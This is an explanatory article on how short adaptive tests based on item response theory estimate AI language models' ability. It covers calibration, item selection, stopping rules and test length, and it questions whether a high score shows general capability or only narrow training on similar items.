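# How far a short adaptive test can establish general capability in AI systems

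## What a short adaptive test would have to show

In a computerized adaptive test, a program chooses each question based on the test-taker's earlier answers. The next question is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. The method dates from the 1970s. Business school admission tests and nursing licensing exams use it, among others, because an adaptive test can often match the precision of a conventional one with about half the questions. Researchers now apply the method to AI systems, mainly large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. For these systems, a few dozen questions can replace several thousand.

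It is less clear what a good result would establish. A high score may reflect general capability, meaning competence across a wide range of tasks, including kinds of task the system wasn't specifically trained to do. It may also reflect training on questions much like those in the test.

### Items, item banks and the cost of a full test

Testing specialists call a single scored question or task an item, and the collection a test draws from an item bank. Most AI benchmarks are fixed tests, in which every system answers the same items and the score is usually the percentage correct. Evaluators learn little from many of the answers, because a strong system will almost always solve an easy item and a weak one will almost always fail a hard one. An adaptive test leaves out most of the items that are much too easy or too hard for the system being tested.

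This requires an estimate of how hard each item is, made in advance from the answers of earlier test-takers, which is called calibration. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) used the recorded answers of more than 3,000 language models to five public benchmarks. From most of these records they estimated each item's difficulty and how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A new model starts at the middle of the scale. After every answer the program re-estimates the model's ability, written θ, which runs from about −3 for models that do little better than guess to about 3 for the strongest. It then picks the next item at random from the five that should narrow the estimate most. The test stops once the uncertainty around θ falls below a set threshold, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 5,600 items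 in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short text, θ estimated from 41 items differed by an average of 0.157 from θ estimated from the whole item bank.

The most obvious reason to want so few items is cost. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line tasks for AI agents, reports that one full run costs about $285 for the cheapest model and about $30,581 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A single task takes 94 minutes on average. The software-engineering benchmarks in *EarlyEval* (2026), a proposal for stopping agent runs early, cost less. One pass over SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and one over SWE-bench Multimodal costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. Developers who test dozens of versions of a system pay for a run each time.

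Much of the money spent on running full benchmarks also yields little extra information. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and cites evidence that, on several widely used ones, fewer than 20 percent of the items give nearly the same results as the full set. However, adaptive selection can take longer than running a whole test in parallel, because the items must be given one after another or in small batches. Each model also gets a different sequence of items, which makes results harder to compare and reproduce.

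### Two systems with the same score

Suppose an item bank holds five kinds of item: arithmetic word problems, number series, verbal analogies, short programming exercises and school science questions. Two systems each take a 40-item adaptive test drawn from this bank, and both score θ = 1.5 with the same small margin of error.

System B is broadly capable. Its developers did not specially prepare it for these five kinds of question, and it answers them as competently as it does most other work. System N got its score through narrow training. Its developers produced a very large number of practice questions of the same five kinds and trained the system on them until it did well. They could have done this without seeing any item in the bank or meaning to deceive anyone. When asked to assess an insurance claim or find the fault in unfamiliar software, System B does about as well as an evaluator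 would expect from its score, while System N does badly. Real systems presumably lie somewhere between the two, but an evaluator who sees only the score of 1.5 cannot tell which of them a given system resembles.

To say that a system "scored 1.5 and is therefore highly capable" is to make three claims at once.

- **The precision claim:** the score is close to what the system would have obtained on the whole bank, and a second short test would give much the same result.
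- **The general-factor claim:** the score reflects a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between results on different tests.
- **The transfer claim:** the system's performance would stay high on tasks for which nobody trained it.

Evidence for the precision claim is plentiful and fairly easy to collect. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a trial in which 38 language models took both a full bank of medical questions and an adaptive test that used 1.3 percent of them. The ability estimates from the two tests correlated at 0.988, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the short test reproduces the long one. It has no bearing on System N, because practice on medical exam questions would raise scores on both tests, and the two could agree just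 as closely. The same limit applies to most work on shortening benchmarks. Ling and colleagues define success in this field as staying within a chosen tolerance of the full benchmark's result at a lower cost, so a method can succeed completely even if the full benchmark measures something narrow.

Testing the general-factor claim requires a different kind of study, one that gives many dissimilar tests to many systems and checks whether the systems that do well on one test also do well on the others. An ability estimate from HellaSwag alone cannot show this, however precise it is.

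Even a well-established general factor would not settle the transfer claim for any particular system, because correlations describe the group of systems they were computed from. Even if past systems that were good at number series were also good at drafting contracts, a developer could still build a new one that is good only at number series. Support for the transfer claim has to come from tasks the system was not prepared for, or from reliable knowledge of how it was prepared.

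Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, has long distinguished reliability from validity. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes reliability as the stability of results across repeated measurements and validity as the extent to which a test measures what its designers intended. The precision claim concerns reliability, while the other two claims concern validity, and adding items of the same kind does not support them.

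### Why a few tasks can suffice for people

Intelligence tests for people also infer a great deal from a few tasks. A finding by the English psychologist Charles Spearman helps support that inference. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he compared schoolchildren's rank in various subjects with their ability to tell apart musical tones, shades of grey and weights. Among boys at a preparatory school, every pair of measures correlated positively. Rank in classics correlated with rank in French at 0.83 and with rank in mathematics at 0.70. Mathematics correlated with musical talent at 0.51, and the weakest correlation, between musical talent and pitch discrimination, was 0.40.

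Spearman went on to ask how strong such links would be if the measurements contained no error. In a village school, the average correlation between gradings of the children's intelligence and tests of their senses was only 0.38. But the gradings of intelligence agreed with one another at just 0.55, and the sensory tests at just 0.25, so errors of measurement were bound to weaken any link between the two sets. His correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the other two:

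0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1

Spearman concluded from this and similar results that a single common function lay behind all the different performances. That is a large conclusion to draw from a calculation on 24 children, and Spearman himself wanted far more corroboration before anyone accepted it as a general principle. The weaker observation that abilities rise and fall together across people is enough to justify a short test, because a person's results on a few tasks then help predict their results on the tasks left out. Spearman also saw that such predictions hold only on average, since the best musician in the preparatory school was far from the top in his studies.

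Second, a test score can stand for a wider ability only if the test-takers have not rehearsed the test, or have at least rehearsed it to a similar degree. Spearman warned that mixing practised and unpractised people could ruin the results entirely. He estimated that trained observers could distinguish shades of grey four times as close together as untrained observers could, but that long practice hardly improved the judgement of weights. He found no usable data on how training affects intelligence, so he could only try to choose children with similar schooling.

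A related assumption is that people acquire their skills through a general ability to learn. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, uses chess as the example. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it very well must have learned it, and Chollet takes this as a sign that the same person could learn many other things. A person's high score in a narrow field is therefore some evidence of broader ability, because learning is the only way they could plausibly have reached it.

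### Why neither support is secure for AI

The correlations came from people and may not hold for machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, argue that a correlation needs a population, and that machines do not form one as people do. A programmer can write a program that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones, a pattern that would be very odd in a person. An evaluator cannot solve this problem by picking the tasks that best indicate general intelligence in people, because simple programs can do well on one such task, completing number series. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought it unclear whether machines had a general factor at all.

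Part of this argument is out of date. The thousands of language models whose answers Li and colleagues used are a population of sorts, and researchers have since found common factors in the benchmark scores of such models. But that population changes quickly, and a relation found among last year's models may not hold for a new one. Ling and colleagues identify this as the main risk of methods that predict the result on one benchmark from results on others, and recommend checking such methods on models that were not used to build them.

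The assumption about practice is weaker. Chollet, who sees intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, points out that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. The chess argument then fails, because the skill need not have come from a general ability to learn. Developers also have strong incentives to build for a specific test. Chollet notes that winning entries on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, are often so specialised for the competition that nobody can use them on the real problem behind it.

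Keeping test items secret could partly restore the assumption, but AI evaluation has mostly not done this. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) notes that psychologists also test people with collections of problems but withhold those problems from the people they will test, whereas AI benchmarks are often public. Li and colleagues have released their calibrated item banks, which lets other researchers check the work but also lets any developer train on the items.

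### An early proposal and an early objection

The idea of judging machines by human mental tests is older than today's language models. Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, proposed that AI should be, in significant part, "Psychometric AI", the attempt to build systems that perform at least solidly on all established and validated tests of intelligence and mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. They also wanted their robot, PERI, to cope eventually with tests it had never seen. In practice, however, they worked on one subtest at a time. PERI could solve the block-arranging puzzles of a well-known adult intelligence test with an algorithm made for puzzles of that type, and the next target was a subtest in which the test-taker arranges pictures to tell a story.

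Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, objected that IQ tests rely on the test-taker being more than a collection of specialised algorithms for answering common test questions. This is true of every human, and even of an ape, but it might not be true of a computer. A computer with one routine for patterns in shapes, another for number sequences and a third for verbal analogies could earn a respectable IQ and be "next to useless" at anything else. Adding more tests, as Bringsjord and Schimanski suggested, brings back the problem of deciding which abilities to test.

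Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describe a program of about 960 lines that looks for keywords, identifies the type of question and applies a matching rule. It could continue number and letter sequences and complete words from a list, but had no method for most other common types of question. On twelve IQ tests it averaged 96, close to the human average of 100. That average somewhat overstates the program's ability, because people rewrote most of the questions in a form it could read, and it received the score of a random guess for questions that nobody could enter, such as those with pictures. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, and were higher on tests that relied on mathematics and pattern-finding than on those that relied on general knowledge and language. Sanghi and Dowe expected it to fail a non-standard test because it would not recognise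 the questions. An evaluator who had given it only the test on which it scored 112.5 would have had no sign that it might fail a non-standard one.

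## How an adaptive test turns answers into an ability estimate

An adaptive test can't score systems by the percentage of items they answer correctly. A strong system and a weak one may both get about half their items right, because the program gives the strong one harder items. To place both on the same scale, the program needs a statistical model of how the chance of a correct answer depends on the system and the item. Item response theory (IRT) supplies a family of such models.

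### The chance of a correct answer

The simplest IRT model describes each test-taker by one number, ability θ, and each item by one number, difficulty b. The chance that the test-taker answers the item correctly is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Ability and difficulty share a scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. That chance is 0.5 when ability equals the item's difficulty, 0.73 when ability is one point higher, and 0.88 when it is two points higher.

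This one-parameter model assumes that every item separates strong from weak test-takers equally well. Real items differ in this respect, so the two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

If a = 0.5, a test-taker one point above an item's difficulty has a 0.62 chance of answering correctly and a test-taker one point below has a 0.38 chance, so the answer does little to tell them apart. If a = 2, the chances are 0.88 and 0.12, so the answer distinguishes them much better.

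Multiple-choice items raise a further problem, because a test-taker with no idea of the answer will sometimes guess it. The three-parameter model therefore adds a floor, c, below which the chance never falls:

P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

With four equally plausible options, c is about 0.25, and a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5 percent of the time.

According to *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021), these models all assume that a single θ captures everything about the test-taker that affects the answers, and that the chance of success rises with θ. They also assume local independence, which means that among test-takers of the same ability, those who solve one item are no more likely than the others to solve the next.

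### Calibrating the item bank

Calibration starts from a table with a row for each earlier test-taker and a column for each item, filled with ones for correct answers and zeros for wrong ones. Nobody yet knows the test-takers' abilities or the items' difficulties, so the statistician has to work out the items' values from the table alone.

The most common way to estimate the item values is marginal maximum likelihood. It treats the earlier test-takers as a sample from a population whose abilities follow a distribution, usually a bell curve. A computer then searches for the item values that make the whole table of answers most probable, averaging over that distribution. A seemingly simpler method estimates every test-taker's ability alongside the item values, but each new test-taker then adds an unknown. Chen and colleagues explain that, with a fixed number of items, this method's item estimates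 do not settle on the true values however many people take the test. The problem eases when the number of items is also large.

Calibration puts all the items on one scale even if test-takers answer different sets of items, as long as those sets overlap enough. Because the items share a scale, two systems can later take quite different tests and receive comparable estimates.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so statisticians usually set the average ability of the calibration population to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. On this scale, the score of 1.5 that Systems B and N both received is 1.5 standard deviations above the average of the systems used for calibration. If the evaluator had calibrated the bank on a stronger group of systems, the same performance would have produced a lower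 score.

Calibration also provides little information about items that no earlier test-taker could solve. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, point out that the items none of their calibration models solved all receive in effect the same maximum difficulty. A new model stronger than all of those would quickly reach these items, and the test could not distinguish the hard ones from the very hard ones. They propose recalibrating regularly with newer models.

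### Estimating the ability of a new test-taker

When a new system takes the test, the program holds the item values fixed and treats θ as the only unknown. Write u = 1 for a correct answer and u = 0 for a wrong one. For any candidate value of θ, the probability of the answers the system actually gave is the product, over all the items so far, of P for each correct answer and 1 − P for each wrong one:

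L(θ) = Π P^u (1 − P)^(1−u)

Multiplying the probabilities in this way is legitimate only under local independence. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ at which L is largest. In the two-parameter model, that is the value at which

Σ a(u − P) = 0

The program searches for the ability at which the number of correct answers expected under the model equals the number observed, with each item weighted by its discrimination. Two systems that each solve 10 of 20 equally discriminating items will therefore get different estimates if one of them faced harder items.

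If every answer so far is correct, L keeps growing as θ grows, so the method gives an estimate of infinity. If every answer is wrong, the estimate is minus infinity. Both cases are common in the first few items of a test, so programs often begin with a Bayesian estimate. They multiply L by a prior, a distribution that describes which values of θ are plausible before any answers come in (typically the bell curve of the calibration population). The estimate can then be the peak of the resulting curve (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate) or its mean (the expected a posteriori, or EAP, estimate).

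A prior pulls every estimate towards the average. Han (2018), in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, reports that test developers often prefer maximum likelihood for this reason, and that operational tests may use EAP in the early stages and switch to maximum likelihood for the final score. The prior lowers the estimate for an AI system much stronger than those in the calibration data. This effect weakens as the system answers more items, but it may still be noticeable after only 20 or 30.

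### Choosing the next item

A predictable answer tells the program little, and Fisher information makes this exact. For the two-parameter model, the information that an item carries about a test-taker of ability θ is

I = a² P(1 − P)

An item's information is greatest when P = 0.5, where it equals a²/4, and falls towards zero as the outcome becomes certain. Because information depends on the square of a, doubling an item's discrimination quadruples its maximum information. Guessing lowers the information because some correct answers are due to luck. At θ = b, an item with c = 0.25 provides about 0.15a² instead of 0.25a².

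The standard rule is to compute I for every unused item at the current estimate and to give the item with the highest value. Suppose the estimate is 0 and the bank offers three items:

- an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, which carries 0.56;
- an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1, which carries 0.34 because the test-taker will probably fail it;
- an item with a = 0.8 and b = 0, which carries 0.16 because it separates test-takers poorly.

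The program gives the first.

### Five steps of a test

For example, suppose a bank holds several items at every tenth of a point of difficulty, all with discrimination a = 1.5 and no guessing. The program starts from a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and uses the MAP estimate of ability.

With no answers yet, the estimate is 0, so the program picks an item of difficulty 0. The system answers correctly. Maximum likelihood would now give an infinite estimate, but the prior keeps it finite. The new estimate is the θ at which the upward push from the answer, 1.5(1 − P), equals the downward pull of the bell-curve prior, θ. This happens at θ = 0.49. The program next picks an item of difficulty 0.5, and the test continues as follows.

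| Item | Difficulty | Answer | New estimate of θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.0 | correct | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.5 | correct | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.3 | correct | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The first answer moves the estimate by 0.49 and the fifth by only 0.20, because each new answer is weighed against more earlier evidence. The standard error in the last column measures the remaining uncertainty and equals 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The prior counts as one unit of information, and each item adds its own I, recomputed at the latest estimate. After five items the total is 3.67, so the standard error is 1/√3.67 = 0.52. With an estimate of 0.54, the system could still easily be below average.

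Choosing items based on earlier answers doesn't bias the result in this model, because the choice of the next item depends only on answers that are already part of L, so the formula for L keeps the same form. Chen and colleagues cite proofs that, under suitable conditions, the estimate still converges on the true ability as the test gets longer.

However, the rule has weaknesses in a short test. Early on, the estimate may be far from the true ability, so the item that looks most informative may reveal little about the test-taker. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) adds that Fisher information is an inaccurate guide to precision when the test-taker has answered only a few items. One response is to average the information over the range of abilities that are still plausible. Another is to save the highly discriminating items for later. An item with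 a = 1.5 gives more information than one with a = 1 when its difficulty matches the test-taker's ability, but if the estimate is two points off, the two give almost the same amount.

The rule also repeatedly selects the most discriminating items and leaves others unused, and Han writes that operational tests rarely apply it in its pure form. Heavy use makes an item more likely to leak. Li and colleagues' random choice among the five best items is one standard way to spread use across more items.

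Greedy selection can also distort what the test covers. In the bank with five kinds of item, the number series might have the highest discrimination. A program that maximised only information could then draw most of its 40 items from that one kind. Test designers prevent this with content balancing, which reserves a share of the test for each kind of item. This lowers the calculated precision somewhat, because the program sometimes has to skip the most informative item.

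### Stopping, and how long a test must be

Many adaptive tests for people have a fixed length so that everyone has the same workload. Equal workload matters less for AI systems, so the test can stop once the standard error falls below a chosen threshold, as Li and colleagues' test does. Choosing the threshold is a matter of judgement. *Development and Validation of an Item Bank for Depression Screening*, which simulates an adaptive questionnaire for people, compares thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6.

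On a scale with a standard deviation of 1, a standard error of 0.3 is a reasonable target. It gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.59 on either side of the estimate, so a score of 1.5 would mean an ability somewhere between about 0.9 and 2.1. The number of items this takes follows directly from the formula for information. If every item matches the test-taker's ability perfectly and nobody guesses, each contributes a²/4. Leaving the prior aside, after n items the standard error is

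SE = 1 / √(n a²/4) = 2 / (a√n)

and solving for n gives

n = 4 / (a² SE²)

For SE = 0.3 and a = 1, this comes to 44.4, or 45 items. With a = 1.5 it comes to 19.8, or 20 items. So the "few dozen items" mentioned in descriptions of adaptive tests is the number needed for moderate precision when the items are moderately discriminating. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, so a standard error of 0.15 would need 178 items at a = 1.

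These figures are best cases. If each item is one point too easy or too hard, the test needs 57 items instead of 45 at a = 1, and 34 instead of 20 at a = 1.5. More discriminating items lose more from a mismatch, so they reach their full value only once the program has a good estimate of the ability. Guessing also lengthens the test. With c = 0.25 and difficulties equal to the test-taker's ability, the test at a = 1 needs 75 items instead of 45.

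Published values of a are directly comparable only if they use the same formula. Han, like many psychometricians, multiplies a by 1.702 inside σ. An item with a = 1 under that convention has a = 1.702 under the one used here, so the calculation gives 16 items instead of this section's 45.

Actual test lengths also depend on how well the bank covers a given ability. When Hofmann and colleagues used a standard-error rule to decide when to stop testing successive versions of one language model during its training, the test needed about 20 items for the earliest versions and more than 80 for some versions from the middle of training.

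### Tests that only decide pass or fail

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a system is above a threshold. A test for that purpose can stop much sooner when the answer is obvious. The usual procedure is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Hu, Shih and Chen (2025), in *A pre-rule for the sequential probability ratio test*, describe how it works in classification tests. The evaluator sets a cut score and an indifference region around it, within which a mistake in either direction would do little harm. After every answer, the program computes the likelihood ratio

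LR = L(upper edge of the region) / L(lower edge of the region)

The system passes once LR reaches (1 − β)/α and fails once LR drops below β/(1 − α), where α is the tolerated chance of passing a system whose ability is at the lower edge and β is the tolerated chance of failing one whose ability is at the upper edge. The test continues while LR is between these two limits.

Suppose the cut score is 1.0, the indifference region runs from 0.7 to 1.3, and both error rates are 5 percent. All items have a = 1.5, and b = 1.0 because items at the cut score are the most useful for this decision. Each correct answer then multiplies LR by e^0.45, or about 1.57, and each wrong answer divides it by the same amount. The limits are 19 and 1/19. LR is about 15 when correct answers lead by six and about 23 when they lead by seven, so the test ends when the numbers of correct and wrong answers differ by seven.

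A system with an ability of 2.0 solves 82 percent of these items and passes after about 11 items on average. A system exactly at the cut score solves half of them and needs 49 items on average. If the evaluator halves the width of the indifference region, the required lead rises to 14 and the average test length at the cut score rises to 196 items.

Evaluators usually cap the number of items. If the program reaches the cap without a decision, it chooses the decision whose limit is nearer. Bartroff, Finkelman and Lai (2011), in *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing*, warn that the true error rates are then often well above the nominal ones, because Wald's limits assume a test that can run indefinitely. They propose a stopping rule with limits that account for the maximum length and that evaluators can find by simulation. An evaluator who reports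 a 5 percent error rate from a capped test should therefore have checked that rate with the cap in place.

### When items overlap

All these calculations add up the information from separate items, which is valid only under local independence. *Modeling Sequential Dependencies in Progressive Matrices* lists several ways this assumption fails in tests of people. Some items share content, some can be solved with the same alternative strategy, and test-takers may learn from earlier items. In reading tests, for example, several questions refer to one passage, and a reader who misunderstands it may get all of them wrong. *Item Selection Methods for Computer Adaptive Testing With Passages* notes that ignoring such links overstates the precision of ability estimates and biases estimates of item discrimination.

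The size of the overstatement depends on the residuals. A residual is the difference u − P between the actual answer and the chance the model gave it. Under local independence, the residuals of different items are uncorrelated at a given ability. Suppose instead that they have an average correlation ρ, and that n items each carry information I. The estimate depends on the sum of the weighted residuals, a(u − P). Each term has variance I, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρI, so the variance of the sum is

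nI + n(n − 1)ρI = nI(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For a reasonably long test, the error in θ is roughly this sum divided by nI. Its variance is therefore (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/(nI), and the information the test really carries is the inverse:

nI / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0, this is the familiar nI. With any positive ρ, it approaches a ceiling of I/ρ as n grows.

The 20 perfectly matched items with a = 1.5 each carry 0.5625 units of information, which gives a reported standard error of 0.30. If ρ = 0.05, their real information is 11.25/1.95 = 5.77, and the real standard error is 0.42. With 100 items, the reported standard error would be 0.13 and the real one 0.33. However many items are added, the real information cannot exceed 0.5625/0.05 = 11.25. A standard error of 0.3 requires 11.11, which is so close to that limit that reaching it would take 1,520 items instead of 20.

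The ceiling applies only if new items are as closely related to the old ones as the old ones are to each other. Suppose the 20 items come in four groups of five, with a residual correlation of 0.25 within each group and none between groups. The average correlation is again about 0.05, and the 20 items provide only as much information as 10 independent items. But adding new groups lowers the average correlation, so 40 items in eight groups restore the intended precision. An evaluator whose items overlap therefore gains more from adding questions on new material than from adding more on the same material.

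There is little evidence on how large ρ is in AI benchmarks. A quick exploratory project in 2026 tried to estimate it for Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics, using about 70 language models and roughly 1,000 items. As the method changed, the estimate fell from 0.0391, which relied on a mistaken bias correction, to 0.0019, 0.0013 and finally 0.0008. The last figure implies a ceiling equal to about 1,260 independent items. Random subsets of 200 items gave 0.0015 ± 0.0010, so a small benchmark could hardly have produced a usable estimate. The derivation also assumes that all items are equally informative, which the project's author acknowledges is false, and it uses differences between models in place of repeated runs of one model.

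If 0.0008 is roughly right, overlap between items has little effect on a short test of this kind. Forty items would lose about 3 percent of their information, while 1,000 items would provide only as much as about 556 independent ones. The figure may not carry over to an adaptive test, which does not draw its items at random and may favour a cluster of similar ones. The figure also describes departures from an ability that the project defined by Omni-MATH alone. Anything that helps a model equally on all the items becomes part of θ and does not appear in the residuals.

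### Item values that do not hold for the test-taker

The standard error covers the luck in which items a system gets right. It is calculated on the assumption that the difficulties and discriminations from calibration apply to the system being tested. Sometimes they don't. Testing specialists call it differential item functioning when two test-takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering the same item correctly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a reading passage on a subject that one group has more experience with.

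A simple version adds a term g for how much easier an item is for this test-taker than for the calibration population:

P = σ(a(θ + g − b))

Suppose that a system's true ability is 0.7 and that every item in the bank is 0.8 points easier for it than the item's calibrated difficulty, perhaps because of its training. Its chance of success on each item is then the same as that of an ordinary system with an ability of 1.5. The program will choose the same kinds of item for both systems, arrive at about the same estimate and report about the same standard error. A longer test would reduce the standard error, but the estimate would still be about 0.8 points too high.

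Statisticians can detect such shifts when enough items remain unaffected to anchor the ability scale. When g is the same for every item, Chen and colleagues' analysis implies that an evaluator cannot separate g from ability using the answers alone. The evaluator then needs evidence from outside the item bank.

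## How few questions are enough, and for which systems

According to the formulas for test length, 20 to 75 items give moderate precision, provided that the item values from calibration hold for the new system. Researchers can check this without running the models again, because they already have many language models' answers to entire benchmarks. They simulate a short test from the recorded answers and compare its result with the result on the full set. The criterion for success varies between experiments. It may be the same ability estimate, the same percentage correct or the same ranking of models, and the number of items needed depends partly on which criterion is used.

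### Reproducing the full result

In the HellaSwag trial by Li and colleagues, 41 adaptive items estimated ability, as measured by the whole item bank, with an average error of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items and 0.198 for a fixed selection of 97. Loosening the stopping threshold from a standard error of 0.1 to 0.3 cut the test to 30 items, the minimum, and raised the average error only to 0.165. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the average error was 0.064 with 48 adaptive items and 0.103 with 100 random ones. The gap was smaller on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, where the average error was 0.155 with 70 adaptive items and 0.167 with 100 random ones.

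These figures can also be used to check the test's own standard error. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 0.1, the average absolute error should be about 0.08. The TruthfulQA result fits this, but the average was about twice as large on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The difference could arise because the item values suit some models poorly, or because a few very weak or very strong models reached the 500-item cap before the test met its threshold.

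Adaptive testing has less of an advantage when the goal is to estimate the percentage correct, the figure most benchmark users see. Li and colleagues converted their ability estimates into expected percentages. On HellaSwag, the 41 adaptive items were off by 2.0 percentage points and 100 random items by 2.4. On WinoGrande the errors were 4.8 and 4.9 points, and on TruthfulQA the random items did slightly better, at 2.1 points against 2.3. The adaptive tests were about as accurate as the random ones with 30 to 59 percent fewer items, which is a useful reduction. But most of the 99 percent reduction from the full HellaSwag benchmark comes from stopping early, which an evaluator can also do with random items.

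The medical trial in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* supports the same conclusion. Its bank holds 2,815 unpublished multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national examination, and the item values come from more than 40,000 medical students instead of from earlier models. In simulations, an adaptive test needed 58 items on average to reach a standard error of 0.316, compared with 89 for a test with random items. The 38 real models needed 37 adaptive items on average, which cut the testing time per model from nearly seven hours to about eight minutes.

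The number of items needed varied widely around that average. Models close to the average student needed 23, while OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the trial, needed 73. The bank was too easy for o1, whose ability on the full bank was 2.25. Most items have a difficulty near 0, and the hardest is at 1.44. By the information formula, an item with a = 1 and b = 0 provides only about a third as much information about o1 as about an average student.

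The short test also ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank. This is closer agreement than its precision would suggest, since five of the models had full-bank abilities between 0.97 and 0.99, and a test with a standard error of about 0.3 should often swap models that close together. The correlation of 0.988 is a safer guide to what a repetition would find. Of the 38 models, 34 also answered 141 open-ended medical questions. Their scores correlated with the adaptive estimates at about 0.83, so the estimates reflect more than skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

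### Better scoring and better choice of items

Unlike an ordinary short test, an adaptive test scores answers with an IRT model instead of counting the correct ones, and it chooses items to suit the system. Hofmann and colleagues measured the effect of each difference separately. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 language models, then tested six other models, using between 61 and 94 versions of each saved during training. They compared random items with a percentage score, random items with an IRT score, and adaptive items with an IRT score.

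One measure was how far off a model's rank on one benchmark was as a prediction of its rank on a similar benchmark. The pairs were two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and two tests of common sense. Another measure was how much the score fluctuated between saved versions of a model during training. It is the total size of all the rises and falls divided by the net change over training, so a score that rises steadily gets a value close to 1. Lower values are better on both measures.

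| Measure | Items | Random items, percentage score | Random items, IRT score | Adaptive items, IRT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rank | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation during training | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

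With 100 items, the adaptive test improved on the ordinary one by 8.2 ranks. IRT scoring, which can be used without adaptive selection, accounted for 6.3 of them. Adaptive selection accounted for most of the reduction in fluctuation, 11.7 of 13.7 points. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that scoring improves validity and adaptive selection reduces variance. That fits the results for tests of 50 items or more, but with 10 items scoring contributed more than adaptive selection to both improvements.

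Li and colleagues also found that IRT scoring helps by itself. They ranked models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and again on a set of elementary mathematics questions from another benchmark. The two rankings correlated at 0.50 when based on percentage scores and at 0.74 when based on IRT ability estimates.

Adaptive selection also helps avoid mislabelled items. If the answer key is wrong, strong models tend to be marked wrong, so calibration gives the item a low discrimination and the program rarely selects it. In trials by Hofmann and colleagues, random 100-item tests from MMLU, a broad benchmark of academic and professional knowledge, contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 in adaptive tests of the same length.

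Choosing items adaptively helps most in very short tests. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied adaptive testing to eight benchmarks that measure whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. A "correct" answer is one that is scored as safe or truthful. On three of the benchmarks, 10 adaptive items predicted the full score with 18 to 34 percent less error than 10 random ones. With 25 items the advantage fell to between 4 and 21 percent, and with 50 items random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. When the target was a combined score over all eight, adaptive choice did better than random choice up to about 100 items.

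### Ranking models with 2 percent of the items

Evaluators often want to know only which of several models is best. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, designed an adaptive test for this purpose. It also handles tasks with graded scores, such as summaries and translations, where an answer is rarely just right or wrong. The test questions several models side by side and continues only with neighbours in the ranking that it cannot yet separate with 95 percent confidence. When further questions to either of two models could separate them, it favours the one that is cheaper to run.

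In each of five rounds, Balkır and colleagues calibrated the items on 17 of their 21 models and ranked the other four. The budget was the cost of 20 items per model, on average 2 percent of the full set. They scored the rankings by Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The adaptive test reached 0.75, or about 87 percent of pairs in the right order. Random items at the same cost reached 0.62, or about 81 percent.

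A fixed set of the most discriminating items reached 0.71. It did best on four of the nine combinations of task and scoring method, the same number as the adaptive test.

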